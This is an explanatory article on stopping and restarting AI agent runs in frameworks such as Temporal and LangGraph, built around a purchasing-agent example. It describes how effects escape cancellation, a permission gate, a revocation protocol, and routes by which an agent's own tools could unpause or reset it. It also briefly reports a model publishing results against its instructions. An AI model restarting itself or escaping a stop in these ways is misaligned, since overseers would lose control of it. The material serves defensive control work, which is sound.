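### Effects after a cancellation or timeout

A tool can keep running after the run that called it is cancelled. Programs often run a blocking tool, which does nothing else while it waits for a reply, on a separate worker thread. Cancelling the run stops the main program from waiting for the tool, but the thread continues. In all five Python frameworks, the tool took effect after the caller learned that the run was cancelled.

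Python can interrupt an asynchronous tool, which hands back control while it waits. Khan tested such tools in LangGraph, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's, and cancellation prevented the tool's effect in all three. In LangGraph.js, the same kind of tool still finished, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt it. Whether cancelling the purchasing agent prevents a payment may therefore depend on how the payment function is written, which the operator can't see from the cancel button.

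The frameworks differ more on timeouts. The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program, and the effects still occurred after it expired. CrewAI has its own limit but reported the timeout only after the tool had finished, so the caller waited past the deadline and the effect happened anyway. OpenAI's framework rejects a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

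### What Temporal prevents

Khan ran the same tests on Temporal (server version 1.31.2, with automatic retries switched off). Temporal's design does prevent repeated effects. An activity that had finished before an approval wait didn't run again on replay.

The design doesn't prevent activities from taking effect while a workflow waits for approval or after a timeout. One workflow ran an activity in parallel while waiting for an approval signal. The activity took effect during the wait, and a later rejection couldn't undo it. Cancellation stopped an activity that sent heartbeats but not one that didn't. An activity that overran its time limit took effect after the caller had learned of the timeout.

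Temporal documents how cancellation and timeouts work and never suggests that waiting for a signal in one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't treat these results as a gap between what Temporal promises and what it does. His test also used an approval wait inside the workflow, not Workflow Pause, which does hold back activities that haven't started.

### A gate in front of every effect

Khan argues that a framework has three options when an approval step and a consequential action run in parallel. It can make the action wait for the person's decision, which gives up some parallelism. It can let the action happen. Or it can send each action to a component outside the step's schedule, which decides whether the action may go ahead.

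His program SoundGate is a component of the third kind. It runs as a separate process, and a short piece of code around each tool asks it for permission just before the effect. The tool identifies its run and gives the effect a key, such as `pay:invoice-4471`. SoundGate then checks the request in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect for this run, it refuses the duplicate.
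3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the effect.

The gate's check for a cancelled run is a fence, which means it refuses requests from a stopped run at the point where an effect would happen. If the operator cancels the purchasing agent while a worker thread is still preparing the payment, the thread keeps running, but the gate refuses its payment request and no money moves. If the thread can't reach the gate, it must treat that as a refusal too.

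With the gate in place, Khan found no violations in any of the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 runs with live models leaked. The guarantee depends on complete mediation, meaning every effect has to pass through the gate. The wrapper is only 22 lines of Python, but a company has to find every tool that can change something and wrap it. If it misses the email tool, for example, a cancelled agent can still send email.

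The operating system can catch such mistakes. Khan used Linux features to block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error when it first tries to connect elsewhere. The approved payment still has to get out, so a company using this method would presumably need a proxy to forward released requests. Blocking the network also doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared folder that another program reads. Khan prevented this with separate restrictions on files and local connections.

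Even with complete mediation, the gate doesn't cover everything an operator might mean by a stop. It keeps lists of cancelled runs and of released, held and rejected effects, but no list of paused runs. During an approval pause, it holds only the effects the developer has marked as needing approval. If the confirmation email isn't marked, it goes out while the manager is considering the payment.

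The fence also applies only to the run that the operator cancelled. A Temporal reset creates a new run, and if the tool reports the new run's ID, the gate has no cancellation or rejection on record for the payment. A developer could extend the fence to every later attempt at the same purchase by using the invoice number as the run's identity instead.

The gate also can't revoke permission it has already given. If the worker has permission to pay and the operator cancels just before the worker sends the request, the payment still goes through.

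The gate adds little delay. In Khan's measurements, a request from a Python program took about 53 microseconds, or 0.03% of a 200-millisecond payment. When the gate saved each decision to disk before replying, so that its fences would survive a crash, the typical delay was 7 to 11 milliseconds. That is about 5% of the same payment, and negligible compared with the time a manager needs. In this mode, the gate handled about 12,000 requests a second with 128 programs sending them at once.

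Khan also ran 20 τ-bench tasks with the gate and 20 without it. The gate released all 20 consequential actions, and the typical task took 37.3 seconds with it and 37.9 without. He approved every action automatically, so the test shows that the gate doesn't obstruct permitted work, but it didn't measure how long people take to decide.

### Why local signs of stopping are not enough

A gate controls only the effects that reach it. The purchasing agent may have given work to programs elsewhere, each with its own credentials and queue. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (September 2026), Zhu and Wang ask how an operator could prove that none of this work can still cause an effect.

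They begin with a case in which every sign suggests that the agent has stopped. Before the stop, the agent puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. A remote worker then takes the message from the queue and turns the reservation into a completed transaction.

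The operator's observations were correct, but they didn't establish that nothing could still act. The confirmation showed that a service had accepted a request to cancel. In two widely used protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for passing tasks between agents, this doesn't guarantee that the work has ended. The revoked token no longer worked, but tokens derived from it might, and the provider may not check the token again before completing a reservation. The process had exited, but work on other machines may have continued.

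Stopping every program the agent has used would be too broad, because a worker that negotiates for the purchasing agent might also be working for the legal department with separate permission. Zhu and Wang therefore trace effects back to a root, an original grant of authority, which here would be the company's permission for the agent to handle invoice 4471. They say a stop has achieved root-scoped quiescence when no listed service can accept another effect under that grant and the services have accounted for everything they accepted under it before closing.

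### Retiring the authority and fencing each service

In the protocol's first step, a central ledger marks the grant of authority as retired and raises its version number, which Zhu and Wang call an epoch. From then on, nobody can issue or extend permissions under the old version. The same ledger entry fixes the lists of services to check and messages already in transit between them. This doesn't yet stop the payment, because the payment service may not have received the change.

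The protocol then identifies the work that depends on the grant. If the shared worker can do a task under either of two grants, {A} or {B}, and has been using A, it can switch to B in a single recorded step, as long as the task stays the same and its possible effects don't widen. If the task needs both grants together, {A, B}, retiring A leaves no valid basis for the task, so the worker can't continue.

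Next, each service that can produce an effect installs a fence. Let *b* be the position of the fence in the service's own log, and *k* the position at which it accepted an effect under the retired grant. Every accepted effect must satisfy

*k* < *b*

The service rejects anything after the fence. It must also provide a signed receipt for each effect it accepted before the fence that either was still unsettled when the authority ended or arrived after the authority ended. The positions of all these events come from one log, so the method doesn't need different companies' clocks to agree.

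Fences alone leave a gap between services. A purchasing service might report that it has nothing left to send, just before it sends a message, and a payment service might report an empty inbox just before that message arrives. Both reports would be true, but a payment would still be on its way. Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier and require that

messages sent = messages listed at retirement = messages settled

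A message counts as settled when the receiving service has accepted it into work that the check covers, a fence has rejected it, or its enforced expiry time has passed. The protocol compares message identifiers, not totals, so a duplicate of one message can't hide the loss of another.

Finally, a verifier combines the signed reports from all the services and returns one of three verdicts:

- Quiescent: the reports are complete, every fence is in place, and no listed work or message can lead to a new effect under the retired grant.
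- Not quiescent: there is proof of something still open, such as a message in transit.
- Indeterminate: nothing is known to be open, but some evidence is missing or contradictory.

The verifier checks for messages in transit before it checks for missing reports, so if it detects a message in transit, it returns "not quiescent" even when another service hasn't reported. A timeout never changes either negative verdict to "quiescent".

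### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the protocol and tested it on 17 cases. In the most informative ones, a worker process had already scheduled an effect when the stop arrived. The worker confirmed the cancellation, then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

| Method of stopping | Cases | Late effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Authority retired, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
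| Authority retired, fence installed | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, after a restart of the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process using outdated records | 1 | Rejected |

The cancellation-only cases show how a payment can still happen after a run is accurately reported as "cancelled". The worker had received the cancellation, but nothing checked for it at the point of the effect. The case without a fence shows that retiring the authority isn't enough either, because the worker had already scheduled its effect, and only the fence blocked it.

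The other cases included missing reports, messages in transit and a switch to a second grant. All 17 gave the expected result. A separate checking program agreed with every result, and it also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified.

The tests are evidence that the small version follows its own rules. They ran locally, wrote harmless records instead of causing real effects, and involved no outside provider such as a payment company or queue service. The general claim relies on a mathematical proof with nine assumptions, including that every effect passes through a listed checkpoint and that each service reports accurately. Real services may not meet these assumptions.

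### The $4,000 payment

Suppose the operator notices the wrong supplier and retires the agent's authority at 10:00:00. The payment service hears of this and installs its fence at 10:00:04. The verdict then depends on when the payment request arrives. (The first three rows assume that everything else has been settled.)

| The $4,000 request | Response of the payment service | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
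| Accepted at 09:59:58 and still being processed | Provides a receipt after installing the fence | Quiescent |
| Accepted at 10:00:02 | Provides a receipt after installing the fence | Quiescent |
| Arrives at 10:00:06 | Rejects it | Quiescent |
| Still in a queue when the verifier checks | Has not received it | Not quiescent |
| Unknown, because the service can't report it | Provides no usable evidence | Indeterminate |

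In the first two rows, the wrong supplier gets the money, but the verdict is still "quiescent", which means that the agent's old authority can't cause another payment. The operator can see from the receipt that the payment to the wrong supplier went through, so someone can ask for a refund straight away.

The example also shows that the run's status is a poor guide to whether the agent is quiescent. If the operator terminates the run in Temporal while the request is still in a queue, the agent isn't quiescent. If the operator only pauses the run but retires its authority and fences every service, the agent seems to meet the definition even though the checkpoint remains. Somebody could resume the run, and the agent could compare the offers again, but the payment service would refuse its request unless someone issued a new grant.

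A payment company is unlikely to install a fence for one customer's agent. The customer could instead run its own payment gateway, give it the only credentials for the payment company, and put the fence there. Khan's gate could do part of this, and Zhu and Wang treat such gates as possible components of their protocol. The gateway would need to record each request it forwarded before the fence took effect.

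### Coordinated shutdown

Lu (November 2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, reaches a similar requirement from the practical problem of testing AI systems before release, when evaluators may relax some safeguards to observe unsafe behaviour. The article proposes designs but reports no experiments. One design, coordinated shutdown, stops both the agent and everything it has started.

The test environment records the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and the permissions that this work uses. The agents can't alter the record. To stop the work, a controller uses the record to cancel running and waiting tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. The controller also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work, and it may have to stop other programs that have already acted on those instructions.

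Lu points out that stopping an agent can trigger another action. A program might monitor the agent's regular signal and begin a task when the signal stops. Suppose the company has a backup program that pays all open invoices if the purchasing agent goes silent, to avoid late fees. Killing the agent would then cause the payment that the operator wanted to prevent, so the controller has to disable the backup program first.

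A verifier then checks for processes still running, tasks still waiting and access still in force. It has to be separate from the software that carried out the shutdown, because that software may wrongly report success. In an emergency, the check runs after the stop so as not to delay it. A successful check confirms only the conditions that the verifier examined.

Lu allows testing to resume after a stop once people have checked the configuration and reviewed any saved state they intend to reuse. This fits the third view well, since the saved state can stay as long as it can't start anything unreviewed.

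Lu accepts that a controller without a full list of tasks may have to interrupt unrelated work. In the same situation, Zhu and Wang's protocol returns the verdict "indeterminate", and the operator still has to decide whether to stop the shared worker. If the unlisted work might involve payments, interrupting the legal department for an hour is probably less harmful than letting that work continue.

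### Where proof runs out

Some services can't supply the necessary evidence. Suppose the agent has sent an order to a supplier's system that offers no fence, no expiry time, and no way to check what became of a request. The system may have discarded the order or may be about to ship the goods, and no verifier could tell which from outside. Zhu and Wang return "indeterminate" for any stop that depends on such a service, and that verdict is permanent if the service never changes.

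Many real stops would probably end this way today, because few services offer fences tied to a customer's grant of authority. This is a serious practical objection to the third view, since a company that waited for proof might never call any agent stopped. But the verdict is still useful, because the operator learns from it which service to contact or cut off.

The proof also covers only the services on the list. An agent that can write and run its own code may find a route that nobody listed, as OpenAI's internal model did when it published results in a public repository against its instructions. Zhu and Wang's result does not cover unlisted routes. Network restrictions like those in Khan's tests can make the list more trustworthy by blocking routes that nobody thought of.

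Stopping a run doesn't undo its past effects. Lu notes that a shutdown can't necessarily reverse a change to another organisation's system or recall information already sent out. Zhu and Wang treat any compensation as separate work that needs its own authorization, so the purchasing agent would need a new, narrower grant to request a refund.

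## Who can restart a stopped run

Few services can reject a payment because a company has withdrawn an agent's authority. Until more can, whether the purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier after a stop depends mainly on who or what can restart it. Restart authority is the technical ability or permission to make a stopped run continue. The operator has it, but a schedule, a recovery job, another agent or even the purchasing agent's own tools may have it too.

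Some restarts continue the stopped run. Others create a new run with the same task, which can happen even after the operator has terminated the old one.

### Resuming by command

In Temporal, one unpause lets the payment start unless someone has also paused the payment activity. In that case, according to Temporal, both pauses have to end first.

Someone who can't unpause a paused run may still be able to reset it. A reset terminates the run and starts a new one, which presumably isn't paused. A company that restricts who may unpause runs should therefore restrict resets too. After a run has been cancelled or terminated, a reset is the only way to restart it.

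In LangGraph, one call with the `thread_id` continues a stopped thread. According to LangChain, a program can list the checkpoints of every thread by omitting the identifier, which is useful for building an admin page. Someone with access to the database can therefore find a stopped thread without already knowing its `thread_id`. Only deleting the thread prevents this.

### Retries and automatic recovery

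Temporal can retry a whole run as well as a single activity. According to Temporal's list of events, a failed run's closing event can identify the new run that a retry started. A run that an operator terminates hasn't failed, so it shouldn't trigger a retry.

A pause is less reliable here because the run's time limits still apply while it is paused. Suppose the developer gives the purchasing agent a one-week limit and a retry policy, and the operator pauses it for ten days. The run would time out on the seventh day, and the server could presumably start a new, unpaused run. Before a long pause, an operator should check whether the run has both a time limit and a retry policy.

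After a crash, any Temporal worker can take over an open run, so killing every worker stops the purchasing agent only until one of them starts again. But restarting a worker doesn't continue a run that the operator has paused or closed.

DBOS handles recovery inside the application because it has no central server to hand out tasks. When the application starts, DBOS finds workflows the previous process left unfinished and continues them from their last completed steps. If an operator stopped an agent by killing its process, the agent would resume when a reboot or a colleague's update restarted the application. Cancelling the workflow gives it a different status, so automatic recovery should skip it, but a person can still resume it by command.

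LangGraph's library leaves recovery to the developer. A thread whose first checkpoint was lost in a crash looks the same as one that was never used, so LangChain suggests recording each accepted request in a separate table before calling the graph. If an operator deletes the purchasing agent's thread, a recovery job that reads this table could find the request with no checkpoints and start the purchase from the beginning. To prevent this, the operator has to mark the request as withdrawn as well as delete the thread.

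### Schedules

A schedule exists independently of the runs it starts, so stopping a run leaves its schedule in place. Suppose a schedule starts the purchasing agent every Monday to deal with unpaid invoices, and on Friday the operator pauses the unfinished run. What happens the next Monday depends on the schedule's overlap policy, which determines what to do when the previous run is still open. Temporal's *Schedule* describes the effect of each policy.

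| Overlap policy | The paused run | Monday's new run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Skip` (default) | Stays paused | Never starts |
| `BufferOne` | Stays paused | Waits for the paused run to close, with room for only one waiting run |
| `BufferAll` | Stays paused | Waits, as do later runs up to a limit |
| `CancelOther` | Receives a cancellation request | Waits until the paused run has closed, which may require an unpause |
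| `TerminateOther` | The schedule terminates it | Starts immediately |
| `AllowAll` | Stays paused | Starts immediately |

Under the default policy, the next purchase can't start while the current run is paused, but it can once that run is terminated. With `BufferOne` or `BufferAll`, a purchase may already be waiting behind the paused run, and terminating that run would let the purchase start. `TerminateOther` is the worst setting for an investigation because the schedule ends the run that the operator wanted to preserve and starts another.

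The operator can prevent all of this by also pausing the schedule, and can explain why in its notes field. But a person can still start a run from a paused schedule with the `trigger` command, and a later backfill can start all the runs that the schedule missed. Temporal also has a setting that pauses a schedule automatically after a failed run. This setting does not apply to cancellations or terminations, so it would not pause the schedule if the operator terminated the purchasing agent for choosing the wrong supplier.

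In Temporal's older cron jobs, the timetable is instead a property of the run, so terminating that run should end the series. LangChain's server also has scheduled runs, called crons. It manages them separately from threads, so an operator who deletes a thread should check for a cron that could start the purchase again.

### Starting the same task again

The purchasing agent may work for a parent agent that handles the company's finances. If the operator pauses the purchasing agent, the parent waits for an answer and may eventually give up. If the operator terminates it, the parent receives an error straight away, and its model might delegate the purchase again.

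The workflow ID can prevent this. A company might use `invoice-4471` as the ID for every attempt to pay that invoice, and Temporal allows only one open run with a given ID. When the parent tries to start a second one, Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id* gives three possible outcomes, depending on the conflict policy:

- `Fail`, the default, refuses the new run and returns an error.
- `Use Existing` also refuses it, but returns the ID of the paused run.
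- `Terminate Existing` ends the paused run and starts the new one.

(The Go version of Temporal's library normally returns the existing run instead of an error, so a parent agent written in Go could mistake the paused run for a new one.)

Once the first run has closed, a separate reuse policy applies. The default, `Allow Duplicate`, lets anyone with permission start another run under the same ID. `Allow Duplicate Failed Only` blocks a new run only if the previous one completed, so it allows one after a termination. After a cancellation, it blocks a new run only if the code's cleanup left the old run with the status `Completed`.

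Only `Reject Duplicate` blocks a new run regardless of how the last one ended, and even that block is weak. The policy comes with the request to start a run, and Temporal notes in its .NET reference that a later request could change it. The server can check only the closed runs it still retains, so the block disappears when the retention period ends, and presumably also when somebody deletes the old run. A schedule adds a timestamp to the workflow ID, so its runs never share an ID with one that a person started as `invoice-4471`. The reuse policy concerns new starts, so it probably doesn't prevent a reset.

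Dapr, another system for running workflows, is stricter. Version 1.18 removed the policy for reusing IDs, and Dapr's *Breaking change on workflow id reuse policy* updates the documentation to state that an ID can't be reused after a workflow completes or fails. This protects better against an accidental repeat, but someone can still deliberately start the purchase again with a new ID.

### Permissions in LangGraph

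The open-source library has no users or roles. A program with write access to the checkpoint database can continue any thread in it. Limiting a program to read-only access does not fully prevent a restart, because the program could copy the saved state to another database and continue from there. LangChain's tools for checking callers do not apply to the library on its own, so the company has to control access to the database and add its own checks to the application.

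LangChain's hosted server requires an API key by default, but self-hosted servers have no default authentication. If a developer's application uses one key for everyone, the server treats every request as coming from the key's owner, whichever employee made it. To tell employees apart, the developer has to add custom authentication, which is available only on LangChain's cloud service and on self-hosted servers with an Enterprise plan, according to LangChain's *Set up custom authentication*.

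The developer can then write authorization handlers, functions that allow or reject requests. A handler can distinguish between six actions: `create`, `read`, `update`, `delete`, `search` and `create_run`. None of these is specifically for resuming, because continuing a thread means creating another run on it. A handler that allows `create_run` therefore allows both new work and the resumption of stopped work, unless it also checks the details of the request.

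The server uses the most specific handler that matches the request, or a general handler if none matches. If the developer has written neither, the server accepts the request by default, according to LangChain. The safer pattern is to write a general handler that refuses everything and separate handlers that allow particular actions, and LangChain gives sample code for this.

*PYSEC-2026-2328*, an entry in OSV's public database of security flaws, describes one in Aegra, a server that uses the same kind of handlers. If a developer had not registered a handler, Aegra did not check who owned a thread before creating a run on it. A logged-in user who knew the identifier of a colleague's stopped purchase could presumably have continued it. The entry advises anyone who can't update immediately to write a handler that checks ownership.

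Ownership may still be the wrong test for who can resume a stopped run. If the purchasing agent's thread belongs to the employee who requested the purchase, an ownership check lets that employee resume it, even if a security team stopped it. Developers should also check less obvious ways to connect. An older guide, LangChain's *Setting up Custom Authentication (Part ⅓)*, says that the company's Studio interface could still connect by default after a developer added custom authentication, unless the developer disabled that access.

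### Permissions in Temporal

Temporal Cloud divides runs into namespaces, each with its own users and settings. A person or program can have `Read`, `Write` or `Namespace Admin` access to a namespace. Temporal's *Permissions reference* lists the commands each level allows.

`Read` lets a user view a run's history and query its state. `Write` lets a user pause, unpause, start, signal, reset and terminate runs, and change schedules. The company therefore can't use these levels to let a night-shift operator pause the purchasing agent without also letting them unpause it.

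Custom roles don't solve this. Their permissions cover operations such as creating namespaces and managing users, but not commands for individual runs. According to Temporal's *Manage custom roles*, a custom role can extend but not narrow what a user's predefined role allows.

More people may have `Write` than the namespace's own list of users shows. A person with the `Project Write` role has it in every namespace of that project. Account owners and global administrators automatically have `Namespace Admin` in every namespace, and the company can't revoke that access without removing their role. Developers also get `Namespace Admin` for the namespaces they create, though an administrator can revoke it. Hatchet added a viewer role in August 2026 that, like Temporal's `Read`, lets people look at runs but not trigger or modify anything. Such roles help keep people who only need to view runs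 from restarting an agent, but they don't separate permission to stop an agent from permission to restart it.

A self-hosted Temporal server accepts every command from anyone who can reach it over the network, unless the company configures an Authorizer, a component that checks each request. Temporal warns that this default isn't secure for production. A custom Authorizer receives information about the caller and the command, so it can let an employee pause runs but not unpause them. This is the clearest way to separate the two permissions in Temporal, but the company has to write and maintain the code.

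### The agent's own tools

An agent can restart stopped runs itself if its tools can reach the runtime. This is easy to overlook in Temporal Cloud, because workers need `Write` permission to collect tasks and report results. Temporal's *Roles and permissions* describes `Write` as the level for both running workers and operating workflows. If the purchasing agent can run code on the worker's machine and read the worker's API key, it can unpause or reset runs just as the operator can.

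While paused, the purchasing agent couldn't unpause itself from its main program, because the server gives that program no tasks. But a tool that was already running could send an unpause request as its last step, and a second agent that shares the key could also send one. The purchasing agent could also have scheduled another run for Monday before it was stopped.

The best protection is to keep the worker's key out of reach of code the model writes, as Anthropic does with access tokens for its hosted agents. The tools can run in a sandbox with network access only to the services they need, which shouldn't include the runtime. If an agent needs to start other runs, the company can put a small program between the agent and the runtime. This program accepts requests for new tasks but has no function for unpausing or resetting old ones.

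### The name on an unpause

If the purchasing agent resumes and pays the wrong supplier, the company will want to know who allowed it. Temporal records every unpause in the run's history, with the identity and reason the caller gives. Temporal's *Interface*, the reference for the unpause request, lists both as optional text, so a script could give the operator's name or leave the identity blank, and an employee could enter only "fixed" as the reason.

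Temporal introduced Principal Attribution as a pre-release feature in April 2026, according to its *Server Changelog*. The server takes the caller's identity from their login credentials and records it in the event. Temporal says that callers can't forge this record, unlike the older identity field. Cloud customers have to ask Temporal to enable the feature for a namespace, and companies that run their own server have to switch it on and use an Authorizer that identifies callers.

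According to Temporal's *Events and Event History*, the new field contains an email address for a person on Temporal Cloud, and the name of a service account or details from a security certificate for a program. If six employees use the same script, the record will show the script's account, not the employee who ran it. Similarly, if an agent uses its worker's key, the record would show an unpause by the worker's account, which should at least look suspicious, since workers don't normally unpause runs. Each person who can lift a pause needs their own credentials for the record to be useful.

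### The purchasing agent, by stop and by route

Suppose the operator stops the purchasing agent on Friday while it waits for the manager's approval, so no payment is in progress. The company uses the default policies and has a weekly schedule. In the LangGraph version, the operator either uses the server's `interrupt` option to stop the active run just before the approval step, or deletes the thread after checking that nothing is running.

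| Restart route | Temporal: paused | Temporal: terminated | LangGraph: run cancelled, thread kept | LangGraph: thread deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's command | Unpause or reset | Reset, while the history exists | One call on the thread | None |
| Retry policy | Blocked, unless the run times out and starts again | Not triggered | Ends with the cancelled run | Nothing left to retry |
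| Schedule or cron | Skips Monday's run | Starts a new run | Can start a new run | Can start a new run |
| Worker restart or recovery job | No workflow tasks for this run | No workflow tasks for this run | A job could continue the thread | A job could start again from a separate record |
| Parent agent delegates again | Refused if it uses the same workflow ID | New run | Continues the thread or starts a new one | Starts a new thread |
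| Another caller with the identifier | Can unpause with `Write` access | Can reset or start again with `Write` access | Can continue if no handler refuses | Can only start from the beginning |
| Agent's own tools | A tool still running could unpause | A tool still running could start a new run | The same, if it can reach the server | The same, if it can reach the server |

Once a run has closed, a cancellation in Temporal resembles a termination. None of the four ways to stop a run blocks every way of restarting it. Terminating a run protects better against an accidental unpause, while pausing it protects better against a restart by the schedule or the parent agent. An operator who wants both protections can pause the run, disable the schedule, and tell whoever manages the parent agent before terminating the run.

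A manager's approval can also restart an agent that is waiting for one, and more than one person may be able to give it. Withdrawing the request in the approval program is safer than relying on every approver to notice that the purchase has stopped.

### A hold that one named person can lift

Some stops call for something stronger than either a pause or a termination. If the security team suspects that a supplier has hidden instructions in its offer, it may want nobody except the lead investigator to restart the purchase. Such a hold would need several things:

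1. The runtime or a program in front of it records the hold separately from an ordinary pause, with the name of the person who can lift it.
2. Lifting the hold requires a permission that operators, workers and the agent itself don't have.
3. The hold applies to the task, such as paying invoice 4471, so that a reset or a new run can't get around it.
4. The record of lifting it contains an identity that the server has checked.

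Neither Temporal nor LangGraph has this built in. With permissions alone, a Temporal Cloud customer can probably get closest by giving the purchasing agent its own namespace and removing everyone else's `Write` access. Account owners and global administrators could still lift the pause, and so could the agent's workers unless the company revoked their access too. Without that access, a worker could no longer report the result of a payment already under way.

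A company that runs its own Temporal server could enforce most of the hold with a custom Authorizer. The Authorizer would have to refuse unpause commands, resets, new starts, the combined signal-and-start command, batch operations and schedule triggers, since any of these can restart the purchase. Some new runs may still bypass it, because a parent workflow starts a child through the list of commands that its worker sends back after a task, and a retry involves no outside request. The company would need to disable these routes separately or put a final check in front of the payment, as Khan's gate does.

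With LangChain's server, a handler for `create_run` could check whether a thread is on a list of held purchases and, if so, refuse anyone except the investigator. Other handlers would have to prevent people from editing or copying the thread. A new thread for the same invoice has a different identifier, so the `create_run` handler would also need to check the invoice number.

Langflow, a tool for building agents from visual components, has one part of such a hold. The owner of a program can share it and later revoke the share. According to Langflow, revoking the share prevents new runs and continuations that the system rechecks, including those that resume after a human decision. A colleague who lost access over the weekend couldn't resume the purchase on Monday. But revoking the share doesn't end work that is already running, some public entry points are exempt, and the owner keeps access.

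But the named person may be on holiday when the purchase becomes urgent, and a strict hold on a good purchase could cost the company a discount or leave a factory without parts. Safety rules for machinery have to cover the same problem, since a worker may have locked a machine and gone home.

Rough numbers suggest when a hold is worth this risk. Suppose that without one, there is a 5% chance that a colleague resumes a bad purchase by mistake and loses $4,000. With one, there is a 10% chance that the named person can't be reached in time to release a good purchase, which costs $500. If *p* is the probability that the purchase is bad, the hold saves money when

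*p* × 0.05 × 4,000 > (1 − *p*) × 0.10 × 500

This is true when *p* is above 20%. Adding a deputy lowers that threshold to about 2.4% if the investigator and the deputy are each unreachable 10% of the time, independently of each other, because the chance that neither is available is then 1%. This assumes that the deputy knows why the purchase stopped and is no more likely than the investigator to release it by mistake. Temporal similarly recommends that companies have at least two people in its most powerful role, account owner, but otherwise keep the number small.

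A company can also reduce the pressure to lift the hold by letting employees do urgent work without the agent. An employee can withdraw an order or pay a different supplier with their own credentials while the suspect run stays paused. The employee needs to note this on the held purchase so that the agent doesn't pay again when somebody releases it.

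## What happens to finished work and old approvals on resumption

Suppose an authorized person resumes the purchasing agent for a good reason. The case for pausing relies on the run then continuing where it stopped. The supplier shouldn't get a second email, and the manager's approval should lead to one payment. Whether the run resumes this way depends on the framework and on how the run stopped.

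*Resume Means Resume*, an August 2026 preprint by Khan, compares five agent frameworks whose makers describe resumption in incompatible ways. CrewAI promises that a restored run won't repeat completed work, while LlamaIndex tells developers to make earlier work safe to repeat. LangGraph is designed to reuse the saved results of nodes that succeeded. Moving the purchasing agent from one framework to another could therefore cause it to send a second email without any error message.

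### Six rules for resuming a run

Khan proposes six rules that a framework should follow:

1. A resumed run continues from the last state the framework saved, or from an identical state that it rebuilds from its records (prefix continuation).
2. Each external effect happens at most once, however often the run stops and resumes (effect exactly-once).
3. If someone deliberately goes back to an approval and gives a different answer, the run follows the new answer (fork determinism).
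4. The framework refuses to save state that breaks the developer's own format, such as a payment with no amount (checkpoint validity).
5. One approval allows one resumption, and a stray second copy has no effect (consume-once).
6. Given the same saved data, the framework always makes the same choice about which steps to skip and which to repeat (recovery determinism).

A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six, so he adds that a run must eventually be able to finish.

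The third and fifth rules can conflict. Suppose the manager's "yes" reaches the same checkpoint twice. The second copy may be an accidental duplicate, in which case the agent must not pay again, or an employee may have gone back on purpose to make a second purchase. If the two messages are identical, the framework cannot tell these cases apart. Khan proves that no program can then satisfy both rules, and that choosing at random would be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. The command that resumes a run therefore needs a way to mark a deliberate repeat.

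### How the tests count repeated effects

As in his tests of stop controls, Khan mainly uses short programs without a language model. He lets a step finish, stops the program with an error or kills its process at a fixed point, and then resumes the run. The result doesn't depend on timing, except in the tests of simultaneous resumption.

He counts effects outside the framework. In the tests that use a database, each effect adds a row to a separate ledger that survives when the process dies. This matters because the framework's own state can hide a duplicate. In one CrewAI test, the first method finished, the second crashed, and the resumed run repeated the first. CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values, so the run ended with the correct total of 11 even though the first method's effect had happened twice. If that method had paid a supplier, the supplier would have been paid twice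 while the agent's state showed one payment.

The preprint shares the weaknesses of Khan's study of stop controls, with one author, unpublished code and no reported replication by others. Its results apply to particular versions, and LangGraph had already fixed two related faults by version 1.2.9, the main version tested. The results show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does in real use.

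### Finished work after a pause or a crash

| Framework and version | Finished work after an approval pause | Finished work after a crash during a run | A different answer at the same approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Kept | Repeated | Recorded but ignored |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Kept if the approval is a separate step, but repeated with `wait_for_event`, as documented | Not tested | Followed |
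| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Not tested | Repeated | Not tested |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Kept | The run can't resume after a crash inside a step | Not tested |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | No approval pause of this kind | Not tested, but restoring a saved state repeated nothing | Not tested |

The strongest point in favor of pausing is that a run waiting for a person can survive a machine failure. Khan killed the process during the wait in LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and pydantic-graph. In all three, the approval was still pending afterwards, the effect from before the pause didn't repeat, and the action happened once when the answer arrived. The purchasing agent could wait over the weekend for its manager's approval, lose its machine on Saturday, and still make only one payment on Monday.

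A crash while LangGraph is working is more dangerous. In Khan's test, LangGraph saved a finished task's result, but when he killed the process and continued the run in a new one, the task ran again. This happened with both SQLite and PostgreSQL databases. LangGraph did reuse the results of other finished tasks when one task failed with an ordinary error and the same process tried again.

Khan also killed a two-task program after each of its five saves. Finished work ran again in the first four cases, and in the fifth the run was already complete. The program saved no full checkpoint between its tasks, so the purchasing agent, which has a checkpoint between the email and the payment, is probably at less risk than this result suggests. But if the agent emailed the supplier and notified the warehouse in the same superstep, resuming after a crash before the next checkpoint could send both messages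 again. An operator who plans to resume a LangGraph run should therefore drain it instead of killing the process.

CrewAI repeated completed methods with both of its ways of restoring a run. One of these is the checkpoint feature, which CrewAI promises won't repeat completed work, but it did so in every release tested from April to July 2026. Khan tested flows, which are fixed sequences of methods. He hasn't tested crews, the groups of cooperating agents to which the strongest form of CrewAI's promise applies.

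After a crash inside a step, pydantic-graph could not load the file it had saved, so the run could not resume and no work was repeated. For the purchasing agent, a crash during the payment would accidentally terminate the run. An employee would have to start the purchase from the beginning, and the new run would send another email. The framework's next major version removes this way of saving runs.

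LangGraph 1.2.9 also broke the rule on valid checkpoints by saving a value of the wrong type from a step without raising an error. If this happened midway through a run, an error appeared one superstep later, and LangGraph's own functions for reading the thread then failed. This weakens the argument that a pause preserves evidence, since an investigator may be unable to open the paused run in the normal way.

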